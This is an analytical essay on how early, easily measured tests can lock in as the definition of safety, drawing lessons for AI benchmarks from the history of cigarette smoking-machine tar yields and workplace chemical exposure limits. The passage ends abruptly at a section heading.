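# How the First Measurable Safety Properties Come to Define AI Safety

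## Standards, measurement and lock-in

An AI safety standard is a written test or requirement that developers, buyers and governments use to judge whether an AI system is acceptably safe. Most such standards are only a few years old. It is hard to measure what the public wants to know and easy to measure something close to it, a problem that other industries faced long before AI. Cigarettes, chemicals, cars and computers all came to be judged by early tests that relied on the instruments of the day, and some of those tests stayed in use long after critics had shown their faults.

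The same pull is visible in AI. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda from an international group of scientists, calls for evaluation protocols that different organisations can share. In the same passage, it warns that research benchmarks fail to capture the complexities of the real world. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or prompts with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. If lawmakers, buyers and companies rely on such a test before anyone knows how well it tracks harm, "safe" may come to mean passing the test.

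### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

A consensus standard is a technical document agreed on by a committee of interested parties, such as manufacturers, customers and regulators. A 2004 US statute sets conditions for the bodies that write these standards. Their procedures must have "openness, balance of interests, due process, an appeals process, and consensus" (quoted in Competition Policy International, 2019). Balance should stop a single interest from dominating, and courts may have to decide whether a body has it. In 2019 the US Department of Justice intervened in a testing company's lawsuit against the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization, whose principal members included the antivirus maker Symantec. The department argued that the organisation's status under the statute was an open question of fact.

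A consensus standard is voluntary when it first appears, but it can acquire legal force through incorporation by reference, in which a legislature or agency names the standard in a rule without reprinting its text. In the United States, the standard then has the force of law, according to the Office of the Federal Register. Congress allowed the practice to keep the printed regulations short. In November 2026, NIST's *Standards Incorporated by Reference (SIBR) Database* listed 8,719 separate standards in federal regulations.

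Such a rule normally names a particular edition of a standard, so the law doesn't change when a committee improves the standard. A 2024 Homeland Security rule on marine engineering, for example, names a 2014 edition of the standard for structural steel. Under the 2016 revision of Circular A-119, the White House budget office's (OMB) instructions to federal agencies on using standards, an agency may decline a new edition if it would raise compliance costs by more than the benefits justify. The circular does require periodic review, and many commenters on the draft agreed with an interval of three to five years. Agencies must also prefer consensus standards to rules of the government's own making, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. One stated aim is to spare the government the cost of writing its own. ASTM, itself a large publisher of standards, adds that the circular encourages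 agencies to consider a standard's technical quality and whether its publisher keeps it up to date.

European law instead relies on harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request to supply the detail for a law. A product that meets the standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities take it to meet the law as well. A manufacturer may choose another route, but must then show, without this presumption, that the product meets the law's general requirements. The European AI standards are part of this system.

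Companies may also have to meet a standard that no law requires. A large buyer can write it into supplier contracts, and an insurer can make compliance a condition of coverage.

A standard may contain a test method, a limit, or both. For a roadside breath test, the method specifies how police calibrate the device and how the driver blows into it, so that two officers get the same result. The limit is the alcohol level above which driving is an offence. Chemists and engineers can settle the method largely among themselves, but the limit depends on how much risk a society will tolerate, and countries with similar devices set different limits. A method can also spread without a limit. *Reality Check* (2025), a paper on AI evaluation, criticizes benchmarks because they inform minimum thresholds in regulations and technical standards, yet rarely define what counts as "adequate" performance. People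 reading the scores then decide for themselves which ones are good enough.

### Reliability, validity and proxies

Suppose a bathroom scale always reads 5 kg too low. A person who weighs 70 kg steps on it three times and sees 65 kg each time. The scale is reliable because its readings agree, but it is not a valid measure of body weight because they are all wrong. Another scale might give the same person 64, 76, 70, 67 and 73 kg. Those readings average 70, so the scale has no consistent error, but any single reading could be several kilograms off.

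Validity depends on the use. The scale that reads 5 kg low can still show whether a diet is working, since subtracting one reading from another removes the error. It will also rank a family correctly from lightest to heaviest. But it is unsuitable for a nurse who needs a patient's weight to work out a drug dose. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) reports the same view from Salaudeen and colleagues, who hold that broader claims based on a score need stronger evidence.

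The owner of the scale can find the fault by weighing a bag of known weight. Safety testing for AI has no such bag. Benchmarks differ from rulers and scales, as *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) explains, because they measure abstract qualities indirectly and no definite metric exists for those qualities. Wallach and colleagues, whose framework *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* summarises, therefore distinguish four levels at which to check validity:

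- the background concept, such as the loose everyday idea of a "safe" chatbot;
- the systematised concept, an explicit definition such as "gives no usable help to someone building a weapon";
- the measurement instrument, say 200 prompts and a rule for marking the answers;
- the measurement itself, for instance that the model declined 97% of the prompts.

Something can go missing at each step, and a reader who sees only the 97% has no means of telling where.

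*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, points out that a benchmark can return the same score every time while leaving out much of what it should cover. Repeating the test will not reveal these omissions. Better evidence would come from checking whether the tasks cover the subject, whether the scores agree with other measures of the same quality and differ from measures of other qualities, and whether they predict what happens after release. The survey also describes a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 articles presenting benchmarks for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

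Efforts to make a benchmark more reliable can reduce its validity. Suppose five people label 100 requests as harmful or harmless, and the designers keep only those on which at least four agree. They would drop requests that divide the raters, such as a question about lethal doses of a medicine, which might come from a nurse or from somebody in despair. Laboratories would then agree more closely about the labels, but the test would no longer include the requests where judgement matters most. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) cites a review of 210 safety benchmarks, which found that 94% disclosed uncertainty about their labels and that developers often excluded borderline cases by setting a minimum level of agreement between raters.

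All of these scores are proxy measures. People use a proxy in place of the target property, the thing they want to know or secure, because the proxy is easier to measure. Breath alcohol is a proxy for unfitness to drive, and the tar that a smoking machine collects from a cigarette is a proxy for the tar a smoker inhales. Proxies are unavoidable, and many are good.

A good proxy can become a bad one, however. In a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart argued that a statistical pattern an authority has observed tends to break down once the authority relies on it to control something. He was writing only about monetary policy. A Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography identifies the paper as the first reference to what became Goodhart's law. The best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about British universities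 in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Before a score carries any reward, a high score mostly comes from having the target property, since nobody has a reason to get it any other way. Once sales or licences depend on the score, people look for the easiest way to raise it, which may leave the target property unchanged. A historian studying a failed proxy therefore has to ask whether it was a poor guide from the start or became one after rewards were attached, because the two failures need different remedies.

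### How an early choice can persist

Economists have used the history of the typewriter to explain how a poor standard might survive. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) calls a sequence of changes path dependent if remote events, including chance ones, can have an important influence on its outcome, and uses the keyboard as its example. Christopher Latham Sholes spent about six years after 1867 rearranging the keys of an early typewriter so that its typebars would jam less often. Remington took over manufacture in 1873, and its mechanics nearly completed the layout. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had perhaps 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival designs without the jamming problem were coming onto the market. By the mid-1890s, the industry was still settling on QWERTY despite these alternatives.

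*Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) presents the QWERTY layout as close to the best solution its designers could have found in 1873 to a serious but temporary problem. An early safety test can also be a sensible response to limits that later disappear.

According to David, three conditions locked in the QWERTY layout. First, typewriters and typists depended on each other, since a typewriter was of little use to an office without a typist who knew its keys. Second, each office that bought QWERTY machines made QWERTY more worth learning, and each trained typist made the machines more worth buying. Third, the typists' investment was hard to reverse. Manufacturers could change the keys cheaply, but retraining a typist was expensive, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. For a test method, the equivalent of the typists would be laboratories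 with the right equipment, inspectors who know the procedure and years of comparable results.

W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) models lock-in between two competing technologies, each of which becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. *Path Dependence*, by the economic historian Douglas Puffert, gives a numerical version. Half the adopters initially value technology A at 10 and technology B at 8, and the other half have the opposite preference. Every ten earlier adoptions of a technology add 1 to its value for everybody. Adopters arrive in random order, and at first they follow their own preferences. But if chance gives A a lead of more than 20 adoptions, A becomes worth more than B even to those who initially preferred B, and everyone chooses A from then on. An observer who knew everyone's preferences but not the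 order of arrival could not predict which technology would win.

The logic is starker when one option is better for everyone. Let test A be worth 5 to a company in itself and have nine users already. Test B is worth 8 and has none. Each existing user adds 0.5 to the value of a test, because customers can compare more scores. A newcomer weighs 5 + (9 × 0.5) = 9.5 against 8, and picks A. The next newcomer weighs 10 against 8. Now take the moment when ten companies use A, and ask what each option is worth to one of them:

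| Position of the other nine companies | Value of using A | Value of using B |
|---|---|---|
| All nine use A | 9.5 | 8 |
| Seven use A, two use B | 8.5 | 9 |
| All nine use B | 5 | 12.5 |

Every company would gain 3 if all ten moved together, but a company that moves alone loses 1.5. Two companies are enough to start the shift, because once they have moved, a third gains by following, and the rest then have reason to follow too. Until others join them, the first two get 8.5 instead of 9.5, so either they absorb that loss or someone else compensates them.

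Suppose a regulator names test A in a rule, giving each company an easy way to comply that is worth 4 to it. Using A is then worth 13.5, compared with 12.5 for a joint move to B. The companies would stay with A even if they could coordinate perfectly, although A is still as poor a test as it was before the rule.

### The case against lock-in

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have spent much of their careers arguing that harmful lock-in is rare. They began with the typewriter keyboard in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), which found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. David had relied on US Navy trials in which retraining typists on the rival Dvorak keyboard paid for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis discovered that Lieutenant Commander August Dvorak, who invented that keyboard, had supervised the trials. The ergonomic studies they cite found an advantage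 of at most 2% to 6% for the Dvorak layout.

Sony's Betamax video recorder reached American shops about two years before its rival, VHS. Liebowitz and Margolis recount in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that buyers switched to VHS within months of its arrival because its larger cassette recorded for longer. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan also tested in a laboratory experiment whether market participants would stay with an inferior product, and found no case in which they did. Their 2009 article is quoted in Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021).

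Liebowitz and Margolis's theoretical objection is that the people in Arthur's model are too passive. In one of his examples, technology A's value starts at 10 and rises by 1 with every ten adoptions, while B's starts at 4 and rises by 3. B is the better choice once more than thirty people use it, but each new adopter looks only at present values and picks A. They reply that somebody would notice the money to be made. They recast the technologies as two towns competing for 100 firms. A landowner in town B could profitably spend up to 2,090 on attracting firms, against 1,450 for a landowner in town A, so B should win. Buyers with a little foresight would make that more likely.

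A standard's persistence therefore proves very little on its own. The standard may be as good as any alternative, or it may have turned out badly in a way nobody could have foreseen. Liebowitz and Margolis count lock-in as a failure only where people knew of a better and feasible option, worth more than it would cost, and did not take it.

Puffert replies that this definition leaves out most of what makes path dependence interesting. People usually commit before they can know which option is better, and the outcome still decides who profits. More than half of the world's railway mileage has rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart because the engineer George Stephenson kept the gauge of the coal tramways he had worked on, although engineers have usually favoured a broader one. Puffert also observes that the critics never answered David's argument about who taught typing. The critics have a much stronger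 case on the harm done by QWERTY, but how QWERTY won is still an open question.

Liebowitz and Margolis are confident that markets can escape lock-in because entrepreneurs can profit by selling the better product. In *Path Dependence* (1998), they admit that law has no full equivalent of these entrepreneurs, and they are "less sanguine" about lock-in where new law grows out of old. Safety tests are a harder case for their argument because a test that regulators have adopted is more like law than like a product such as the typewriter. The people whom a bad test exposes to harm are also often not the people who choose it, so there may be no profit in preventing their losses.

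To answer the objection, a historian of a safety measure would have to show that a better measure existed, that the people responsible knew of it, that the benefits of adopting it would have exceeded the costs, and that they kept the old one anyway. Committee minutes and company memos can establish what people knew. Comparing the costs and benefits is usually the hardest part, because it requires estimating the harm that the old measure let through.

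### Three claims and five questions

The idea that early tests come to define AI safety contains three claims, and any of them could be false while the others hold.

One claim is that people choose early measures because they are easy. Some evidence from AI already supports this. According to *EvalSafetyGap*, Bean and colleagues found that 27% of the benchmarks they reviewed relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means using whatever material is easiest to get. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reports that 68% of the safety benchmarks it surveyed use isolated, single exchanges with a model, unlike the way AI systems work in real safety-critical settings. Ease is the obvious explanation, though designers may also have thought single answers were the most urgent danger. The claim would fail for any measure that people chose because it came closest to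 measuring the harm, however much work it took.

Another claim is that the measures persist. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) argues that benchmarks create path dependencies in research by reinforcing some methods and goals and stifling others, and that researchers sometimes turn them into standards with little quality control. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) uses the term "foundational imprints" for early technical and governance choices that leave durable traces in later models. The evidence against this is that individual AI benchmarks are replaced quickly, because models reach the top score and researchers write a new test. That would refute the claim if the new test measured something different, but a harder test of the same easily measured property is still a kind of persistence.

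The boldest claim is that measures change what "safe" means. HELM Safety, a widely known suite, averages a model's results on five benchmarks into one number, and *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) notes that people commonly read this number as a measurement of the model's safety. Benchmark scores also shape purchasing guidelines and model cards, the documents that developers publish alongside their models. Management researchers use the term "surrogation" for treating a measure as if it were the thing it measures, as when a manager who set out to please customers comes to treat the survey score as their satisfaction. Heavy use of a test does not establish the claim that measures change the meaning of "safe", because a buyer can demand a score and still remember what it leaves out.

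AI safety has never been a single concept. People have wanted at least four things from it: that a system gives no help with serious misuse, that it does not harm its users, that it behaves as intended when nobody is watching, and that its effects on society are tolerable. Some of these are much easier to test than others. A researcher can send a model a thousand dangerous requests in an afternoon and count the refusals. Behaviour when nobody is watching is hard to test because testing a model is a way of watching it. Effects on society may take years to appear, and no laboratory can produce them from one model. If researchers choose the easiest properties to measure, they should test refusals far more than the rest.

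Five questions, asked of every case from cigarettes to the European AI standards, keep the three claims apart:

1. What did people want to know or secure?
2. What did the test measure?
3. Who chose the measure, and what did they stand to gain from it?
4. What kept it in place: law, cost, habit, or the lack of anything better?
5. What changed it, if anything did?

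## Cigarettes: the smoking machine and the meaning of "low tar"

In 1964 the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Most public health officials at the time believed that smokers would face a lower risk if they took in less tar, the residue of smoke particles left after subtracting water and nicotine. The target property was therefore the tar a person inhales and, ultimately, their chance of disease. Nobody could measure either of these for every brand on sale, but a machine could smoke each brand and a chemist could weigh what it collected.

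### The machine and the 1966 guidance

The Cambridge Filter Method is named after a glass-fibre pad that traps the particles in smoke. A machine draws a two-second, 35-millilitre puff every minute until the cigarette has burned down to a fixed length. In the American version, that length is 23 millimetres, or 3 millimetres more than the paper around the filter, whichever is longer. A technician then weighs the pad and subtracts the water and nicotine to get the tar yield. Chemists at the American Tobacco Company had described the same puff in 1936, long before the regulation, in a paper on how to smoke cigarettes experimentally.

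On 25 March 1966 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices advertising, told the major manufacturers that they could state the tar and nicotine yields of their cigarettes. They had to hold records of tests done on a smoking machine by the Cambridge Filter Method, and they could not claim or imply any reduction in health hazards. The FTC never intended the machine to imitate a person. It later explained, in a notice in the Federal Register (2008), that no test known in 1966 could accurately reproduce human smoking, so it had thought it most important to have a standard method for comparing cigarettes.

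This was a sensible decision at the time. In the late 1950s, manufacturers competed on tar figures that came from different laboratories and methods, in what became known as the "tar derby". The FTC stopped it in 1960 by persuading the companies to drop such figures from their advertising. The 1966 guidance brought the figures back, now measured by a single method. Convenience clearly mattered, but the FTC knew of no better measure of what smokers inhale.

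The guidance allowed companies to publish yields but did not require them to. In 1970 the major manufacturers agreed to state yields in their advertisements. They also adopted terms such as "light" and "ultra low", which the FTC neither defined nor authorised, for ranges of machine-measured tar. But the advertisements gave the yields as "by FTC method", so smokers could easily take them for an official rating. By 2008 Philip Morris was telling the US Supreme Court that the FTC had required companies to disclose yields. Commissioner Jon Leibowitz called this wrong in a statement attached to the Federal Register notice.

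The method worked well in the laboratory. The FTC's tables gave tar to the nearest milligram and nicotine to the nearest tenth of a milligram. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) later adopted a very similar method, and its companion standard on sampling allows an inspector's tar figure to differ from the declared one by roughly 15% to 20%, depending on how the inspector collects the cigarettes. This margin covers variation between batches as well as between laboratories. Two laboratories on different continents could therefore smoke the same brand and more or less agree. Their agreement was evidence that the method was reliable, but it had no bearing on what happened when a person smoked the cigarette.

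### How the holes work

Because the machine always puffs the same way, manufacturers could lower its readings without changing the tobacco. Their main technique was ventilation, a ring of tiny holes in the paper around the filter. When the machine draws on the cigarette, fresh air comes in through the holes and dilutes the smoke. If the holes supply 80% of each 35 ml puff, only 7 ml comes through the burning tobacco, and a cigarette that would have measured 15 mg of tar without holes measures about 3 mg.

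Two other design changes had similar effects. Faster-burning paper consumed more of the cigarette between puffs, so a machine that puffed once a minute took fewer puffs. Lengthening the paper around the filter made the machine stop earlier and left some tobacco that a person could still smoke.

People smoke differently from the machine. Their lips and fingers can cover the holes, and many smokers don't know they are there. Smokers also want a certain amount of nicotine. When a cigarette delivers less of it, they tend to take bigger, deeper or more frequent puffs, which researchers call compensation. If a cigarette's holes supply half of each 35 ml machine puff, 17.5 ml comes through the tobacco. A smoker who covers enough of the holes to reduce the air to a quarter of the puff, and who draws 55 ml, pulls about 41 ml through the tobacco and gets well over twice as much smoke per puff.

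Smokers of low-yield cigarettes take in nearly as much nicotine per cigarette as smokers of high-yield ones. *Nicotine Yield From Machine-Smoked Cigarettes and Nicotine Intakes in Smokers* (2001), by Martin Jarvis and colleagues, estimated the intake of about 2,000 adult smokers in England from the cotinine in their saliva, which the body makes from nicotine. The lowest-yield cigarettes averaged 0.14 mg of nicotine on the machine, but their smokers took in about 1.17 mg from each one. The highest-yield cigarettes averaged 0.91 mg on the machine, and their smokers took in about 1.31 mg. The machine readings differed by a factor of more than six, while the smokers' intakes differed by about 12%. The study measured nicotine and not tar, but a smoker who draws harder to get nicotine also draws in tar.

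The smoking machine does not even rank cigarettes correctly by how much tar smokers inhale, because its error is largest for the most heavily ventilated cigarettes, which it scores as lowest in tar. A bathroom scale that always reads 5 kg low would still rank people correctly by weight.

### Who knew, and when

Manufacturers knew early that smokers could get more tar than the machine measured. In the early 1980s Brown & Williamson advertised its Barclay cigarette as having 1 mg of tar. Rival companies complained to the FTC that smokers' lips closed off the air channels in Barclay's unusual filter, so smokers got much more tar than the machine measured. The FTC agreed that its own method understated Barclay's tar, and in 1985 a federal appeals court upheld a finding that the 1 mg claim was deceptive.

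They were less open about their own brands. In 2006 the federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled in a racketeering case that the major companies had falsely marketed low-tar cigarettes as less harmful to keep people smoking. She found that they had recognised internally that these cigarettes were no less harmful, and had not told health officials or regulators everything they knew about compensation. Leibowitz adds that company research had indicated decades earlier that lower tested yields did not reduce smoke intake, and that the companies never showed this research to the FTC.

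The yield was probably a poor measure from the start and became a worse one. Smokers would have compensated to some extent for any cigarette that was weaker in nicotine, ventilated or not, so the 1966 figures were always a rough guide. But the FTC dates the worst problems to the 1990s, and attributes them to changes in cigarette design as well as to better knowledge of how people smoke. Once low readings helped sell cigarettes, manufacturers had a reason to design for the test, as Goodhart's law describes. A better test in 1966 would have needed to anticipate products that companies had not yet designed.

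### Fifty years without a visible benefit

Average machine-measured tar per cigarette, weighted by sales, fell from about 22 mg in 1968 to about 12 mg in the late 1990s. If these measurements tracked harm, the drop should have greatly improved public health.

In 1994 the FTC and Congressman Henry Waxman asked the National Cancer Institute (NCI) to assemble experts on the test. Their report, *The FTC Cigarette Test Method* (1996), concluded that lower-yield cigarettes reduced cancer risk slightly, did not affect the risk of heart disease and had an uncertain effect on lung disease. A fall in machine-measured tar from 15 mg to 1 mg did not mean a fifteenfold fall in risk. The experts recommended that the government publish a range of yields for each brand, so that smokers could see how much the yield depended on the way they smoked.

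The FTC proposed changes along these lines in 1997. The cigarette companies argued for keeping the existing test, and public health agencies asked the FTC to wait for a broader review of the science. The agencies' request was understandable, since a second machine figure might only have given smokers another number to misread, but it left the old method in place for another decade.

That broader review appeared in 2001 as an NCI report on low-yield cigarettes. According to the Federal Register notice, the national panel behind it found that the evidence, including the pattern of deaths from smoking, did not indicate any public health benefit from 50 years of changes in cigarette design and manufacturing. The 1996 conclusion had still allowed for a small reduction in cancer. The panel's finding did not establish that the changes had done harm, but the US Surgeon General's 2014 report concluded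 that changes in cigarettes since the 1950s had increased smokers' risk of adenocarcinoma, a common type of lung cancer. It described the evidence against ventilated filters in particular as suggestive but not conclusive.

### From Washington to ISO

By this time the machine had spread well beyond the United States. The tobacco committee of ISO, whose members are national standards bodies, has a standard smoking machine that also takes a two-second, 35 ml puff once a minute. Its conditions differ slightly from the American ones, for instance in butt length, but the holes in the filter dilute the smoke in the same way.

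In *Whose Standard Is It, Anyway?* (2001), Stella Bialous and Derek Yach used internal tobacco company documents to investigate the origins of these standards. They found that the industry had a major role through CORESTA, a Paris-based organisation through which tobacco companies cooperate on research. CORESTA supplied much of the scientific evidence, and it proposed standards that ISO then developed into international ones, including those for tar and nicotine yields. Bialous and Yach concluded that the ISO standards were not an adequate basis for regulating tobacco, and urged health groups to take part in the committees' work.

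Some of this has an innocent explanation. Tobacco companies owned most of the smoking machines and employed most of the people who knew how to run them, so a committee that wanted to know whether laboratories could get the same results had to ask the companies. The members of such a committee were also likely to care a great deal about agreement between laboratories, since they dealt with that problem every day, and none of them had to answer for what smokers inhaled.

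The industry replies that the test was meant only to compare cigarettes under identical conditions. The FTC did intend it that way, and current ISO smoking standards carry a warning that no machine regime can represent all human smoking and that the results are not valid measures of human exposure or risk. But the test is also a poor way to compare what smokers get from different cigarettes. The FTC quotes the consensus of US health agencies that the yields give smokers no meaningful information on the amounts of tar and nicotine they will get, "or on the relative amounts" they are likely to get from different brands. The test compares only how cigarettes behave in the machine, which may be useful to engineers but doesn't help a smoker choose between brands.

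### The withdrawal of 2008

The FTC proposed withdrawing its guidance in July 2008 and received 36 comments. Twenty-seven supported the proposal, including those from the American Cancer Society's campaigning arm, the World Health Organization and a group of 16 US senators. Two took no position. The seven opponents were the four major American manufacturers (Philip Morris USA, R.J. Reynolds, Lorillard and Liggett) and three individuals. One, who had ties to a programme for quitting smoking, thought people could use very low-nicotine brands as a first step. The other two wanted the FTC to repair the test instead of abandoning it.

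The manufacturers argued that a flawed uniform test is better than none, and they wanted the FTC to keep the guidance until a replacement was ready. Philip Morris warned of a new tar derby, in which each company would measure yields in its own way and consumers would be more confused. Some companies also pointed to a bill in Congress that would give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over tobacco. They said that if the FDA then brought the test back, the industry would face two upheavals in quick succession. Lorillard added that the FTC had produced no evidence that the yields misled consumers, and suggested a disclaimer such as "results may vary".

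In 1966 the FTC had preferred one imperfect method to several competing ones. That makes sense if the uniform test ranks products in roughly the right order, because buyers can then use the ranking even if they can't trust the numbers. If the order is wrong, a single test is worse than several. A smoker who saw five conflicting tar figures for a brand might ignore them all, but would be more likely to trust one official-looking figure. The FTC had direct experience of this, because cigarette advertisements implied that it endorsed the numbers even while its own consumer alert told smokers not to trust them.

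Keeping the test until a better one arrived could also have meant keeping it forever. The FTC had been seeking expert help since 1994, and in 2008 scientists still had not agreed on a replacement or a date for one. The agency admitted that it lacked the expertise to design or evaluate such tests, and it had long recommended that Congress consider moving the job to a science-based federal health agency. Bills giving the FDA authority over tobacco had been introduced every year for more than a decade. The companies cited the latest bill as a reason for delay, though most manufacturers had opposed the earlier ones.

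The withdrawal took effect on 26 November 2008, 42 years after the guidance and seven years after the NCI's second report. Companies could still state tar yields if the statements were truthful and not misleading, but they could no longer refer to an "FTC method". In June 2009 Congress passed a law that gave the FDA authority over tobacco and banned the words "light", "low" and "mild" from the following year. No new tar derby followed. But companies kept the product categories under new names, so Marlboro Lights became Marlboro Gold, in packets of much the same colours.

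### The European limits

The EU gave the machine a bigger role than it ever had in the United States by making the yield a condition of sale, whereas the FTC only set conditions for advertising. The EU's tar limit was 15 mg per cigarette from 1993, 12 mg from 1998 and 10 mg from 2004. The current Tobacco Products Directive, adopted in 2014, allows at most 10 mg of tar, 1 mg of nicotine and 10 mg of carbon monoxide per cigarette, and requires laboratories to measure them by the ISO methods.

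The same directive forbids manufacturers to print these yields on the packet, on the ground that the figures had led smokers to believe some cigarettes were less harmful than others. The EU thus still uses a measurement it considers misleading to decide which cigarettes are legal. Manufacturers can meet the ceiling by adding holes to the filter, so it does not reliably limit what anyone inhales. This weakens the argument that a ceiling could still be useful as a backstop even if the yields below it don't help smokers compare cigarettes.

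A Dutch foundation, Youth Smoking Prevention, has been challenging the arrangement since 2018, when it asked the Dutch food and consumer product authority to make sure that filter cigarettes met the limits in actual use. It favoured a method called Canadian Intense, in which the technician tapes over the holes and the machine takes a 55 ml puff every 30 seconds, or 110 ml a minute instead of 35. According to a Rotterdam court document published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, the claimants argued that every filter cigarette on sale in the Netherlands far exceeded the limits when measured this way.

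The country's public health institute, RIVM, has examined the question twice. TabakNee's *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?* (2026) reports that cigarettes in actual use emit on average two to three times as much tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide as the ISO method indicates. TabakNee belongs to the foundation that brought the case, and its language is partisan, but higher emissions are the expected result of covering the holes. Even a twofold difference is about five times the widest margin in the ISO sampling standard for tar, and repeating the ISO test more carefully would not have revealed it.

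The Dutch authority refused the foundation's request, and the dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union as case C-160/20. In its judgment of 22 February 2022, the Court held that the directive permits only the ISO methods. It also rejected the argument that the provision was invalid because the tobacco industry had helped write those standards. But the EU had never published the standards in its Official Journal, because ISO sells them. The Court held that they therefore could not, in general, bind members of the public, although they did bind manufacturers with access to them. It left the Dutch judges to decide what this meant for the foundation.

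The Rotterdam District Court then ruled for the foundation. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026), the Dutch judges held that the ISO standards were not enforceable against the foundation. They also found the ISO method inconsistent with the directive because it took too little account of smokers blocking part of the filter. Philip Morris, British American Tobacco and other companies appealed. The authority and the Dutch health ministry also appealed, although TabakNee reports that they agree in principle that the prescribed method is inadequate.

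On 21 April 2026, in case C-155/24, the Court's Grand Chamber ruled that individuals who have had access to the official and authentic version of the ISO standards cannot demand another method of measuring emissions on the ground that the standards were not published in the Official Journal (Official Journal of the European Union, *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber) of 21 April 2026*, 2026). The foundation had been able to read the standards, so it could not insist on a different test. The Court also required that the standards be freely accessible under a system that is "general, effective, without charge and non-discriminatory". The EU must pay for that access, even where the standards are protected by intellectual property rights.

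The foundation therefore lost its challenge to the ISO method but won the principle that the EU must provide free access to the standards. CEN and CENELEC (2026), two of the European standards bodies, welcomed the judgment and stressed that it left copyright untouched. TabakNee suggests that somebody who had not seen the standards might have more success. Such a challenge would probably no longer work once the EU provides free access, because nobody could then plead ignorance of the standards. The Court did not find that the ISO method measures what smokers inhale.

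### Why the method is still there

The Dutch case comes close to meeting Liebowitz and Margolis's test for harmful lock-in, which requires a known alternative that is worth its cost. The regulators knew of the fault and an alternative existed. In 2018 ISO also published its own intense smoking method. The directive lets the European Commission adapt the measurement methods to scientific developments without a full revision of the law.

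Changing the method would be politically harder for the EU than leaving it alone. If the EU kept the current limits, the new method would in effect make them two or three times stricter, and by the foundation's own account no filter cigarette sold in the Netherlands would pass. Some health campaigners would be delighted, but it would amount to banning most cigarettes through a change in laboratory procedure. If the EU raised the limits to match the new readings, it would have to explain to the public why it had apparently doubled or tripled the permitted tar.

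It is also unclear how much better the intense method would be. Taping over the holes would be an improvement, because manufacturers would gain nothing by adding more of them. But the machine would still puff in one fixed way, so no single figure could describe both a light smoker and a heavy one. There is also little sign that the limits affect health, whichever setting is used. The European Commission's *Evaluation of the Tobacco Products Directive* (2026) reports that smoking in the EU fell from 28% of the population in 2012 to 24% in 2023, and that taxation accounts for about 40% of the decline. It lists health warnings, flavour bans and advertising restrictions among the measures behind the success of EU tobacco control, but not the emission limits. The strongest reason to replace the method may be that a legal limit should restrict what manufacturers can sell.

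After the Grand Chamber's judgment, the case returned to the Dutch Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, which appears not to have issued a final decision by early December 2026. TabakNee thought the tribunal was unlikely to depart far from the Court's answer and hoped for a revision of the directive.

The European Commission (2026) announced in April that it intended to propose a revision before the end of the year. By 12 November a spokesperson would no longer confirm a December date, according to *Commission declines to confirm December timetable for EU nicotine rules*, from Clearing the Air, a news site critical of the plans. The site cited reports that the Commission's internal scrutiny board had stalled the proposal, and rumours of a delay until at least January. Governments are also divided, mostly over newer products. *EU tobacco revision faces pressure from opposing camps* (Clearing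 the Air, 2026) reports that six countries are asking for more analysis of the relative risks of products that don't burn tobacco, while eight others want measures such as plain packaging, broad flavour bans, maximum nicotine levels and a freeze on new nicotine products. The article does not mention the smoking machine among either group's demands.

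## Workplace chemicals: exposure limits adopted in 1971

People who work with solvents or lead dust want to know whether the job will make them ill. Nobody can measure that in advance, but a hygienist can measure how much of a chemical is in the air. Since 1971, American inspectors have compared such measurements with legal limits, most of which the government took from a list that a private committee published in 1968. About 400 of those limits are still in force, although the agency that enforces them considers many inadequate.

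### What an exposure limit measures

A threshold limit value (TLV) is a concentration of a chemical in air, usually averaged over an eight-hour shift, that a committee believes nearly all workers could breathe over a working life without harm. The committee belongs to the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), which despite its name is a private association with no formal ties to the US government. Its first members were public officials, but academics and industry consultants joined within a few years. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the US Department of Labor, sets the TLV's legal counterpart, the permissible exposure limit.

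An example in OSHA's *Air Contaminants* (1993) shows how the averaging works. The limit is 100 parts per million (ppm), and a worker spends two hours at 150 ppm, two at 75 and four at 50. The average is (2 × 150 + 2 × 75 + 4 × 50) ÷ 8 = 81.25 ppm. The employer has complied, even though the air was well over the limit for a quarter of the shift. For some chemicals, OSHA sets a ceiling in addition to the average limit, or in place of it, to prevent short bursts of high exposure.

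An air sample does not measure how much of a chemical is absorbed through the skin. The tables mark some substances with a "skin" designation, but only as a warning. For mixtures, OSHA divides each chemical's concentration by its limit and adds the results. Three chemicals at 500, 45 and 40 ppm, with limits of 1,000, 200 and 200 ppm, give a total of 0.925, and any total up to 1 is acceptable. This calculation assumes that the chemicals' effects are additive, so it does not account for chemicals that do more damage together than the sum of their separate effects.

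The most serious omission is disease that develops slowly. OSHA acknowledges in *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014) that its limits rest largely on acute effects and leave out newer research on chronic effects at lower exposures. A researcher can find out in an afternoon whether a solvent stings people's eyes, but finding out whether it causes cancer twenty years later takes decades of records on how much of it each person breathed.

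Even so, air sampling was a better method than the smoking machine, because it measures air that people really breathe. The limit was the weaker part of this standard.

### Where the numbers came from

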